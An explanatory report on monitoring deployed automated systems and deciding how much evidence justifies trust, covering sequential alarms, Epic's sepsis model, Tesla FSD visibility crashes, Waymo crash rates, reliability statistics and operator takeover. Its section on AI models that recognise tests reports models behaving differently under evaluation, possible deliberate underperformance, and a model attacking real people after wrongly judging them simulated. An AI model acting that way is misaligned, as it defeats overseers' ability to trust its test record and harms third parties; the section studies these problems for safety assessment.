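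An always-valid bound limits false alarms but does not guarantee quick detection of real degradation. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related method, detection takes longer when the harm is smaller.

A long good record can also delay the alarm. When conditions may keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas's test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. Suppose a model's error rate jumps from 5% to 25%, and the limit is 10%. If the jump comes after 1,000 cases, the average passes the limit 333 cases later. If it comes after 10,000, the average takes 3,333 cases to pass the limit. In both cases the alarm comes later still, because it depends on a lower bound that is below the average. The hypothetical operator in the Beta model had the same difficulty after 200 successes.

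To get round this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case, leaving out the earlier successes, and raising the alarm when any of the tests does. However, with so many tests running, there is no longer a guarantee that a false alarm will probably never happen. The average wait for one is only guaranteed to be at least 1/δ cases, where δ is each test's risk of a false alarm. If that risk is 0.1%, the average wait is at least 1,000 cases.

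### Late and missing labels

Labels often take a lot of work to produce because somebody has to check each case. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce the number needed by having another model guess the rest. They then use the few true labels to correct the guesses.

Suppose the guesses imply an error rate of 12% on 1,500 unlabelled cases. On 100 cases with true labels, the guesses imply 13%, but the real error rate is 18%. Adding this 5-point difference to the 12% gives a corrected estimate of 17%. This correction works on average however poor the guesses are, but better guesses make the estimate more precise.

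Zhang and colleagues compared their method with Podkopaev and Ramdas's, which used only the true labels, and with another that used no true labels. At each step they supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones.

| Test | Average error rate passed the limit | Alarm with true labels and guesses | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that became steadily noisier | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
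| A language model that began to receive harder questions at step 200 | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

The method without labels raised no alarm in the image test. Using guessed labels shortened the delay by only 30 or 40 steps, leaving a delay of 160 steps or more. Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% risk of a false alarm in these tests. An operator who wanted a lower risk would have to wait longer for an alarm.

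Late labels are a harder problem than scarce ones, because an audit cannot use an outcome that has not happened yet. In the mental-health simulation, an alarm based on the classifier's precision went off soon after the decline began if outcomes were available immediately. When outcomes were delayed by months to years, as is realistic in mental health, the alarm had still not gone off when the simulation ended.

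*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) considers monitoring a system through proxies, or indirect signs of performance, until the true outcomes arrive. This is reasonable if the proxy still tracks the outcome, but that relationship may itself have changed.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospital alarms for sepsis show what an outcome audit can find. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

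Outside researchers then compared the scores with what happened to patients. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC in these audits ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

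Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for the poor results, including the model's use of antibiotics as an input. Doctors often give antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so they might learn little from a high score.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong and colleagues audited it over 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. They set the alert threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

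| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version was better at every site, but most of its alerts were still false. At the University of Michigan, 1,000 visits would include about 41 sepsis cases. The model would flag about 25 of them, miss 16, and flag about 163 patients without sepsis. For the cases it caught, the typical alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, depending on the site. That lead time could be valuable if staff still paid attention to the alerts.

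The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also differed between hospitals. It was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients and silence repeated alerts.

The audit also has gaps. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that period, who made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The labels are also imperfect. The audit counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered both cultures and antibiotics, so it would miss cases that nobody suspected. And if an alert led to treatment that prevented organ damage, a correct warning might count as a false alarm.

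These results show how well the model worked at four places during particular months, but showing whether it was improving or getting worse would take repeated measurement. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that such monitoring should be routine. Hospitals do not always replace a model that performs poorly in an audit. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

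### Tesla's detection of poor visibility

A car that loses its view of the road has only seconds to warn the driver. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road throughout. In mid-2021 Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. It also introduced degradation detection software, which is meant to recognise when conditions such as glare, fog or dust impair the cameras, and alert the driver.

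The US regulator NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 into Tesla's FSD software in October 2024 after reports of four crashes. By 18 March 2026, when it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), states that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

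Tesla began work on an update to the software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, though it may only have alerted the drivers earlier without preventing the crashes. Tesla has also announced direct photon counting, which it says eliminates the problem of glare. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the updated system or which cars had it.

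Nine crashes show that Tesla's FSD software can fail, but not how often it does. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles, and Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* gives 3.2 million for the upgraded case. Crash reports leave out cases where an alert came in time. They may also leave out some failures, because gaps in Tesla's data kept the company from identifying all FSD crashes uniformly.

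In a letter of 2 July, NHTSA (2026) asked for the missing information, including monthly mileage with and without FSD and counts of the software's correct, missed and false detections. It also divided the warning process into steps and asked how long each one takes.

| Step | What NHTSA asked Tesla | How the warning could fail |
|---|---|---|
| From an obscured view to recognition | How long does recognition take, and which conditions can the software not recognise? | The software treats a poor image as a clear road. |
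| From recognition to a decision | How long does FSD take to decide whether to stay engaged? | The car keeps driving on images it cannot interpret. |
| From recognition to an alert | How long does the driver wait for an alert? | The alert comes too late, or not at all. |
| From the alert to the driver's attention | What does the alert look and sound like, and can the driver dismiss it? | The driver does not notice it or does not understand how urgent it is. |
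| From the alert to disengagement | How long does this take, and does the car slow, brake or steer? | The driver gets control with little time to use it. |

Delays early in this chain reduce the time left for the driver. At 70 miles per hour a car covers 31 metres a second. If recognition took two seconds and the alert one more, the car would travel 94 metres before the driver had any warning from it. (Those times are invented.)

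In 2024, Tesla made its "FSD Degraded" alert less noticeable by changing it from red to yellow and removing its chime. NHTSA asked why, and what research Tesla had done on the effect. Tesla may have had a good reason, since frequent loud warnings can cause alarm overload. NHTSA also asked about changes meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause, and whether these changes led the software to miss more cases of real poor visibility.

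The move to cameras alone removed an independent measurement. Fog and glare affect radar far less than cameras, so a radar could detect a vehicle that the cameras had missed. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that cameras became so good that adding radar made the combined signal worse. Even if that is true for steering, radar could still help reveal when the cameras have failed. NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone.

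Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, which covers a separate investigation of FSD, reports Tesla's general defence that it tells drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. This defence has some force in poor visibility, because a driver watching the road can see the fog, but the driver cannot tell how much fog the cameras can tolerate. In its letter, NHTSA suggests that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard. The agency also asks Tesla about public statements that could mislead drivers, including Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

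Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. By early December, neither the answers nor any outcome of the investigation appeared to be public.

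## How much evidence justifies trust

An alarm on the error rate needs a limit, and someone has to decide how long a machine must stay within that limit before it is relied on. A hypothetical drone inspects bridges for cracks, and its owner will tolerate one serious failure, such as a crash, per 1,000 flight hours. The drone is new and has not failed yet.

### Failure-free hours

If serious failures happen at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of flying n hours without one is

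chance of no failures = e^(−λn)

A drone exactly at the owner's limit has λ = 0.001, so it would get through its first 1,000 hours without a failure 37% of the time. A clean record of that length is weak evidence. The chance drops to 5% when λn reaches ln 20, or about 3, which takes 3,000 hours. After 3,000 failure-free hours, the owner can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the limit. The same reasoning gives a bound for any record without failures:

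upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

The 95% describes the test. A drone no better than the limit would pass at most 5% of the time. If a manufacturer submitted 100 drones that were all slightly worse than the limit, about five would pass, even though none was acceptable. To estimate the probability that this particular drone is acceptable, the owner also needs some idea of how good it was likely to be before the test.

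Good drones often fail the test too. A drone that fails half as often as the owner tolerates has only a 22% chance of flying 3,000 hours without a failure. Even one that fails a tenth as often as the owner tolerates has about a one in four chance of failing the test. The owner could plan a longer test that allows one failure in 4,700 hours, or two in 6,300, but has to choose before the flying starts, because extending the test after each failure gives a bad drone several chances to pass.

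The formula also assumes that each hour is an independent trial. A drone that inspects the same bridge in calm weather for 3,000 hours has mostly repeated one test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) works out what an assessor can claim when test results may be linked. In its driverless-car example, each failure increased the testing required, and consecutive failures increased it further.

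### Detecting a doubled failure rate

Suppose the drone passes and its failure rate later doubles to 2 per 1,000 hours. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a sequential test for choosing between two such rates. It updates a score as evidence comes in and stops as soon as the score is high or low enough to choose one. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer hours on average.

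The score starts at zero. Each failure adds ln 2, or 0.69, because a failure is twice as likely at the doubled rate. Every 1,000 flight hours subtract 1. The owner concludes that the rate has doubled if the score reaches 2.94 (ln 19), and that it has not doubled if the score falls to −2.94. With these limits, the chance of a false alarm is about 5%, and so is the chance of missing a real doubling.

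A drone whose failure rate has doubled fails twice per 1,000 hours on average, so its score rises by 2 × 0.69 − 1, or about 0.39, in that time. The average final score is 2.65, slightly below the upper limit because the test sometimes gives the wrong result. Dividing 2.65 by 0.39 per 1,000 hours gives about 6,900 hours, during which the drone fails about 14 times. At 40 flight hours a week, this takes more than three years.

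If the failure rate rose tenfold instead of doubling, the test would need only a few hundred hours and two or three failures. A fleet of 20 drones would collect 6,900 hours in about nine weeks, but it would still have about 14 serious failures in that time. Pooling their hours works only if the whole fleet has the same problem, as it might after a bad software update. If only one drone has a worn motor, data from the other 19 will dilute the evidence of the fault.

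### Near misses

Owners can learn faster by tracking events that are more common than serious failures. Suppose the drone has 20 near misses for every serious failure, where a near miss means accidentally coming within a metre of the bridge. If near misses double when serious failures do, Wald's test still needs about 14 events, but they take about 340 hours to occur instead of 6,900. Motor temperature, battery voltage and lost position fixes could give even earlier warning.

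Near misses can be used to estimate the failure rate only if they have the same causes as the failures. If gusts of wind cause most of a drone's near misses and motor faults cause most of its crashes, a worn motor can double the crashes while the near misses stay the same. The ratio of near misses to crashes also has to stay the same when the machine is changed. An update that makes the drone brake harder might prevent most near misses without helping it see thin cables, so it could still crash into them.

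Crews also have to keep recording near misses in the same way. If they get tired of logging them, or a manager rewards them for low numbers, the drone will look safer. An owner can check whether drones with more near misses later had more serious failures. But this takes a fair number of serious failures, so most owners would have to pool records from many similar drones.

Companies testing driverless cars can easily count disengagements, when control switches from the car to a human driver. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that the trend in disengagements can help a company plan its testing but should not be used to support claims about safety. As with interruptions of AI agents, the number may fall because the car has improved or because its driver trusts it more.

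### Very rare failures

In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that testing is a poor way to demonstrate extremely low failure rates. For the most critical software on an airliner, the target can be one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single machine. They also calculated that, for an assessor who starts out knowing nothing about a system, n failure-free hours justify only an even chance of another n, so a controller that has run for ten years without failing would have about a 50% chance of running for ten more.

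Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied similar reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. Human driving in the US involved about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

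Showing that a car is somewhat safer than a human driver takes far longer, because the two rates are close. For a car that is 20% safer, Zhao and colleagues quote the RAND figure of about 5 billion miles. The same hundred cars would need about 225 years to drive that far, and at that lower rate they would be involved in about 43 deaths.

Large commercial fleets can now realistically drive 275 million miles. However, a company can collect those miles only by putting its cars on public roads, so most of the evidence meant to inform the decision to deploy them comes after that decision.

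### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a new machine before they test it. Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge by starting with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updating it with test results. But few engineers can justify a complete prior, so they tend to pick a mathematically convenient curve. When a test produces few or no failures, the updated probabilities depend heavily on that choice.

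Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Zhao and others have developed, requires the assessor to specify only part of a prior distribution. In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to cars, the assessor supplies three numbers: the failure rate the engineers were aiming for, the assessor's confidence that the machine already achieves it, and the lowest failure rate any such machine could have. Many priors fit those numbers, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the machine.

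Suppose the drone's engineers aimed for one failure in 100,000 hours, and the owner is 90% confident that they succeeded. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 10% of the probability on a failure rate just above the tolerated one in 1,000 hours, because a barely unacceptable drone is the hardest to tell from a good one. A far worse drone would soon crash, which would make it easier to identify.

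After 750 hours, a drone that meets the goal has a 99% chance of a clean record, and a barely unacceptable one has a 47% chance. Weighting these by the owner's prior confidence gives 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89 for the good drone and 0.1 × 0.47 = 0.047 for the bad one. The good drone now accounts for 95% of the total. In general, if θ is the prior confidence,

failure-free hours needed = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (tolerated rate − engineering goal)

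The table gives the hours this drone would need for 95% confidence that its failure rate is within the limit. The last column assumes that no such drone could fail less often than once in a million hours.

| Prior confidence that the drone meets its goal | Hours needed with no failures | Hours needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 750 | 7,700 |
| 50% | 3,000 | 9,900 |
| 10% | 5,200 | 12,100 |
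| Ordinary test, without a prior | 3,000 | 4,700 |

Strong prior confidence cuts the required flying by three-quarters if the drone flies without failure, but a single failure increases it about tenfold, well beyond what the ordinary test requires. After a failure, the least favourable prior is one in which a good drone is as good as any drone could be and would almost never fail. One failure is therefore strong evidence that the drone is bad.

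The results for cars are similar. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is already 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor with 10% confidence needs 476 million. Putting one death into their formula raises the 69 million to about 1.6 billion.

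Most of the reduction in testing comes from the prior, so the assessor has to be able to defend it. At 95% prior confidence, the formula requires no flying. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior partly on simple safety equipment, such as a separate system that brings a car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify such equipment by conventional methods and look up how often similar equipment, verified the same way, later proved faulty. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also states that relatively high prior confidence could reduce testing to a feasible amount.

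Even so, 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver is a demanding requirement before the car has driven on public roads, and the people most likely to have that confidence are the ones who built it. But under this method, they can never use the car's record to justify a claim that it is safer than the original engineering goal, however long it drives without a death.

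### When past service stops counting

The drone's 3,000 hours may no longer be good evidence that it is reliable if its owner installs a new navigation program, sends it from sheltered bridges to wind turbines at sea, or starts using it to carry tools.

Most updates are small, so discarding the whole record after every change would be wasteful. Zhao and colleagues instead ask how confident the assessor is that the new version or new city is no more dangerous than the old one. They start with a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show that it is as safe as human drivers, and calculate how far the new version must drive to support the same claim.

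| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is larger than the 69 million miles that the old version needed because the assessor began with a strong belief in the old version's design. For the new version, the assessor has only a comparison with the old one, and is not very sure of that comparison.

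Beyond a certain point, a longer clean record for the old version can increase the miles that the new version must drive to justify trust. A very long clean record makes it more likely that the old version was nearly perfect, and the assessor has to allow for the possibility that the new one is not.

A separate safety system can help keep a machine's past record useful after its main software changes. If the safety system catches nearly all dangerous errors whatever the main software does, Zhao and colleagues accept, as a first approximation, that the failure rate stays constant through those changes. They add that new software makes new errors, which the safety system may not catch as well. An assessor who wants to carry a record over therefore has to know which failures the safety system prevented and whether the update affects them. Similar questions arise when the owner replaces the drone.

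### Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers

The best public record of a driverless system in service is probably Waymo's. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. It found that between 2021 and 2024 Waymo's cars, driving with nobody at the wheel, had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for people driving in the same urban areas.

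The main difficulty was deciding what to count as a crash. Companies had to report almost any contact to the federal regulator, including scrapes that no ordinary driver would report, while human drivers leave over half of their crashes unreported. The researchers removed duplicate reports, which left 977 incidents from all companies, and then excluded those that were not on public roads, were not really crashes or happened under manual control. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

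| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected at the human rate | Difference in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 131 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 38 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 21 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 2 | 3% higher |

The Austin result is very weak evidence, because one crash more or fewer would change it completely. The overall result is much more certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75% fewer crashes. Waymo drove most of its miles in Phoenix, where people crash more often than average, but adding up the expected crashes in the table still gives a 67% difference.

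The researchers may have misjudged which crashes people would report, but the errors would have to be large to change the conclusion. They excluded 308 incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars as too minor, and Waymo's rate would match the human one only if about 130 of those belonged in the count. They also checked their judgements against mentions of police in the reports, which appeared for 68% of the crashes they had called reportable and 16% of the rest.

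Differences in where the cars drove are harder to rule out. The study left out motorways for both groups, but Waymo served only part of each urban area, and 48% of its crashes were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Nobody has published the mileage needed to correct for this. The reported 81% reduction in injury crashes also needs some care, because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside to be hurt.

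The study cannot establish whether Waymo's cars are less likely to kill people. They had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 over the same distance. By the 3/n rule, this record rules out only fatal crash rates above about 2.7 times the human rate. Police-reportable crashes are an early indicator of deaths, as near misses are for the drone. The reduction in these crashes varied by type. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, and that difference could be due to chance. There were too few crashes with cyclists to draw a conclusion.

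The results cover Waymo's software up to December 2024, and its cars have changed since. Two earlier comparisons found crash rates 64% and 55% lower than people's, which gives some reason to believe that updates have not made the cars worse. Waymo later reported 82% fewer injury crashes over many more miles. None of this applies to other companies' cars, because only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

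### AI models that recognise tests

Unlike a drone, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, because it can pick up signs that a task is artificial and respond to them. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If the model does behave differently, its test record is like one gathered under other operating conditions, and the assessor does not know how much those conditions differ from real use.

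The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, describes a weakening of several properties that make such systems possible to monitor. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. (An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its makers intend.)

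The 3/n rule can show how much weaker the evidence could be if a model suspects it is being tested. If a model completes 3,000 independent test tasks without serious misbehaviour, the upper bound on its rate of serious misbehaviour is 0.1%. If it suspects a test in 96% of them, and its behaviour in those tasks is no guide to how it behaves otherwise, only 120 useful tasks remain and the bound rises to 2.5%. Treating those tasks as useless is pessimistic, since a model can suspect a test and still behave as it always would.

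Assessors want to know how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge linked awareness of being tested to a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic does little to estimate whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

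Tests can understate a model's reliability as well as overstate it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. When a model correctly inferred that it should respect warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 23% when it supposed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

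Models can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software that others rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise assessors to count bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

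Watching models in real use avoids some of these problems, although even there the OpenAI models mentioned being tested in 5% to 24% of cases. It also means accepting some risk before the evidence is in, as with driverless cars. Companies therefore combine tests with other arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on experience with earlier models to argue that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Applying experience with earlier models to newer ones is like carrying a car's record over to new software, and the report lists among its limitations that models may change suddenly as they are scaled up. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

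METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed one section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

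Their agreement rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or Anthropic's training. An assessor can test capabilities more easily than intentions, though a model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform. The argument from limited capabilities also has to be made again for every more capable model.

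## Deciding whether to continue, restrict or take over

At best, alarms and test records give an operator a probability that a machine has degraded. The probability that justifies stepping in depends on the harm each possible mistake would do and on how well the operator can do the machine's job.

### The expected-cost rule

One mistake is to take over from a machine that was working properly, which wastes time and may abandon a useful task. The other is to leave a degraded machine running. Call their costs C(false) and C(miss), and let p be the probability that the machine has degraded. Taking over has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false), and leaving the machine alone has an expected cost of p × C(miss). Taking over is therefore cheaper when

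p > C(false) / (C(false) + C(miss))

Suppose a drone develops a fault on 1% of its flights. Its alarm sounds on 95% of the flights with a fault and 5% of those without one. Out of 10,000 flights, 100 have a fault, and the alarm sounds on 95 of those and on 495 of the 9,900 flights without a fault. When an operator hears the alarm, the drone therefore has a fault in 95 cases out of 590, or about 16%.

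Suppose an operator estimates a 16% chance that a drone has a fault. If a missed fault does 20 times as much harm as an unneeded takeover, the operator should take over when the chance of a fault is above 1/21, or about 5%, so 16% is enough. If it does only 3 times as much harm, the threshold is 25%, and the operator should let the drone carry on. An operator who correctly takes over at 16% will still find nothing wrong about five times out of six, and a manager who treats those cases as errors will teach the crew to wait too long.

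The answer depends heavily on the fault rate, which the operator may know only roughly. If faults occurred on 0.2% of flights instead of 1%, the chance of a fault after the same alarm would be 3.7%, and even the operator with the 5% threshold should continue.

A second check can help if there is time for one. If another alarm is equally accurate and fails independently, the chance of a fault rises to 78% when it also sounds and falls back to 1% when it stays silent. A second alarm that reads the same sensor as the first would add much less.

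Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, applied expected-value reasoning to the related choice of whether a person or an automatic system should watch for failures. Their method compares the misses and false alarms of each, weighted by how serious those errors are and how often failures occur.

Suppose a person watching the drone would catch 80% of its faults but raise a false alarm on only 1% of healthy flights. If a missed fault is as bad as 20 unneeded takeovers, the automatic alarm's mistakes over 10,000 flights are as bad as 595 unneeded takeovers, and the person's mistakes are as bad as 499. The person is the better choice despite missing four times as many faults. The automatic alarm becomes the better choice once a missed fault is worse than about 26 unneeded takeovers.

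### The risk of taking over

So far, the calculation has assumed that an operator who takes over from a faulty drone always lands it safely. Suppose instead that a healthy drone crashes on one flight in 10,000, a degraded one on one in 50, and a drone taken over in mid-air on one in 500. The last figure must include crashes in the first moments after the takeover, when the operator is still working out what the drone is doing.

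With a 16% chance of a fault, leaving the drone alone means about a 1 in 300 chance of a crash, so taking over is still safer. An operator who is out of practice and crashes on one flight in 200 should leave it alone. If g, d and h are the chances of a crash with a good machine, a degraded machine and a human in control, taking over is safer when

p > (h − g) / (d − g)

The threshold is about 10% for the practised operator and 25% for the other. An operator who crashes more often than the degraded drone should not take over, even when certain of the fault. Operators whose manual skills have faded, as Bainbridge described, can easily be in this position. A fault may also make the drone harder to fly by hand, which raises h just when the operator is most tempted to step in.

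Aviation has figures for one risky intervention, the aborted take-off. AIN's *Should Pilots Rethink Go/No Go Decision* (2015) reports on a review of about 430 million take-offs between 1958 and 2003. Crews aborted 143,000 of them, and 97 of those, or about one in 1,500, ended in a fatal accident or serious damage to the aircraft. The risk was probably much lower when crews stopped at low speed than when they stopped near the end of the runway. The 97 crews were not necessarily wrong to stop, because some of their aircraft might have crashed after taking off.

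### Restricting what the machine does

An operator who is unsure can restrict the machine instead of taking over. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and similar machines, lists several ways to do this. The operator can lower the machine's speed, shrink the area it works in, turn off a skill that depends on a doubtful sensor, allow only low-risk tasks or supervise it continuously.

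Suppose that restricting the drone causes a fifth as much loss as an unneeded takeover, whether or not the drone has a fault, and prevents three-quarters of the harm from any fault. The table gives the expected loss from each choice after the alarm sounds, counting an unneeded takeover as 1 and a justified one again as 0.

| Cost of a missed fault | Continue as before | Restrict | Take over |
|---|---|---|---|
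| 3 | 0.48 | **0.32** | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.61 | **0.60** | 0.84 |
| 20 | 3.22 | 1.01 | **0.84** |

With these numbers, restriction is the best choice whenever a missed fault is between about 1.7 and 16 times as bad as an unneeded takeover. That range covers many of the cases in which an operator without the option to restrict would have to either ignore the alarm or abandon the flight.

A restriction helps only if it reduces the harm from the fault the machine actually has. Halving a drone's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter, which is useful if the drone has become slow to detect obstacles. The lower speed may make a failing battery more dangerous, however, because the flight takes longer. Restricting the Mars helicopter Ingenuity to a short hop did not protect it from featureless sand, which gave its navigation system too little to track.

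*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends giving a degraded mode its own explicit limits, instead of treating it as normal operation with somewhat worse performance. For the drone, these limits might be daylight, light wind and no people within 20 metres. Without written limits, a crew that gets used to the restricted drone may gradually return it to its old jobs.

Closer checking takes more of an operator's attention. By the earlier formula for checking intervals, a machine that becomes 16 times as likely to fail needs checking four times as often, so an operator who supervises several machines may have to hand some of them to a colleague.

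Stopping the machine is the most severe restriction, and it can also be dangerous. The survey's examples are robots that are balancing, supporting a person or holding something hazardous. Such a robot may need to put down its load or retreat before it stops. The survey recommends that operators let a stopped robot resume only after they have resolved the problem and renewed its permission to work. It also recommends limiting repeated automatic recovery attempts, which can add wear and delay.

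### Switching to a simpler controller

Some failures develop too fast for a person to intervene. For these, engineers can build in an automatic switch to a simpler controller. A well-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. The machine normally runs on a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify. A simple, verified controller stands by, and may be able to do little more than brake and hover. A monitor checks the machine's position and speed many times a second and switches to the simple controller when necessary.

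The monitor needs to check only whether the simple controller could still rescue the machine from its present state, not whether the complex controller is making good decisions. The switching boundary is the last point at which a rescue is certain, allowing for delays and the worst thing the complex controller could do in the meantime.

Suppose the drone is flying towards a bridge at 10 metres per second, and the simple controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes v²/2a, or 10 metres. But if the monitor needs up to 0.2 seconds to detect the problem and switch, a faulty complex controller could accelerate during that time. If it also accelerates at 5 metres per second squared, the drone covers another 2.1 metres, reaches 11 metres per second, and then needs 12.1 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch when the bridge is still 14.2 metres away, plus a margin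 for wind and sensor error.

At 1 metre per second, the same calculation gives 0.7 metres, so a drone that has to photograph cracks from a metre away can still do its job if it approaches slowly. A boundary that depends on speed therefore restricts the drone only where necessary.

The condition for returning control to the complex controller should be stricter than the condition for taking it away. If the complex controller regained control as soon as the drone was just outside the boundary, it might fly straight at the bridge again, and the two controllers would keep alternating. For example, the drone might first have to stay at least 25 metres from the bridge for ten seconds, with all its sensors in agreement. If the monitor then has to switch to the simple controller a second time, that controller could keep control and land the drone.

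People also cope badly with rapid switching between manual and automatic control. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, cites an experiment in which a tracking task alternated between the two every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Very short cycles disrupted performance.

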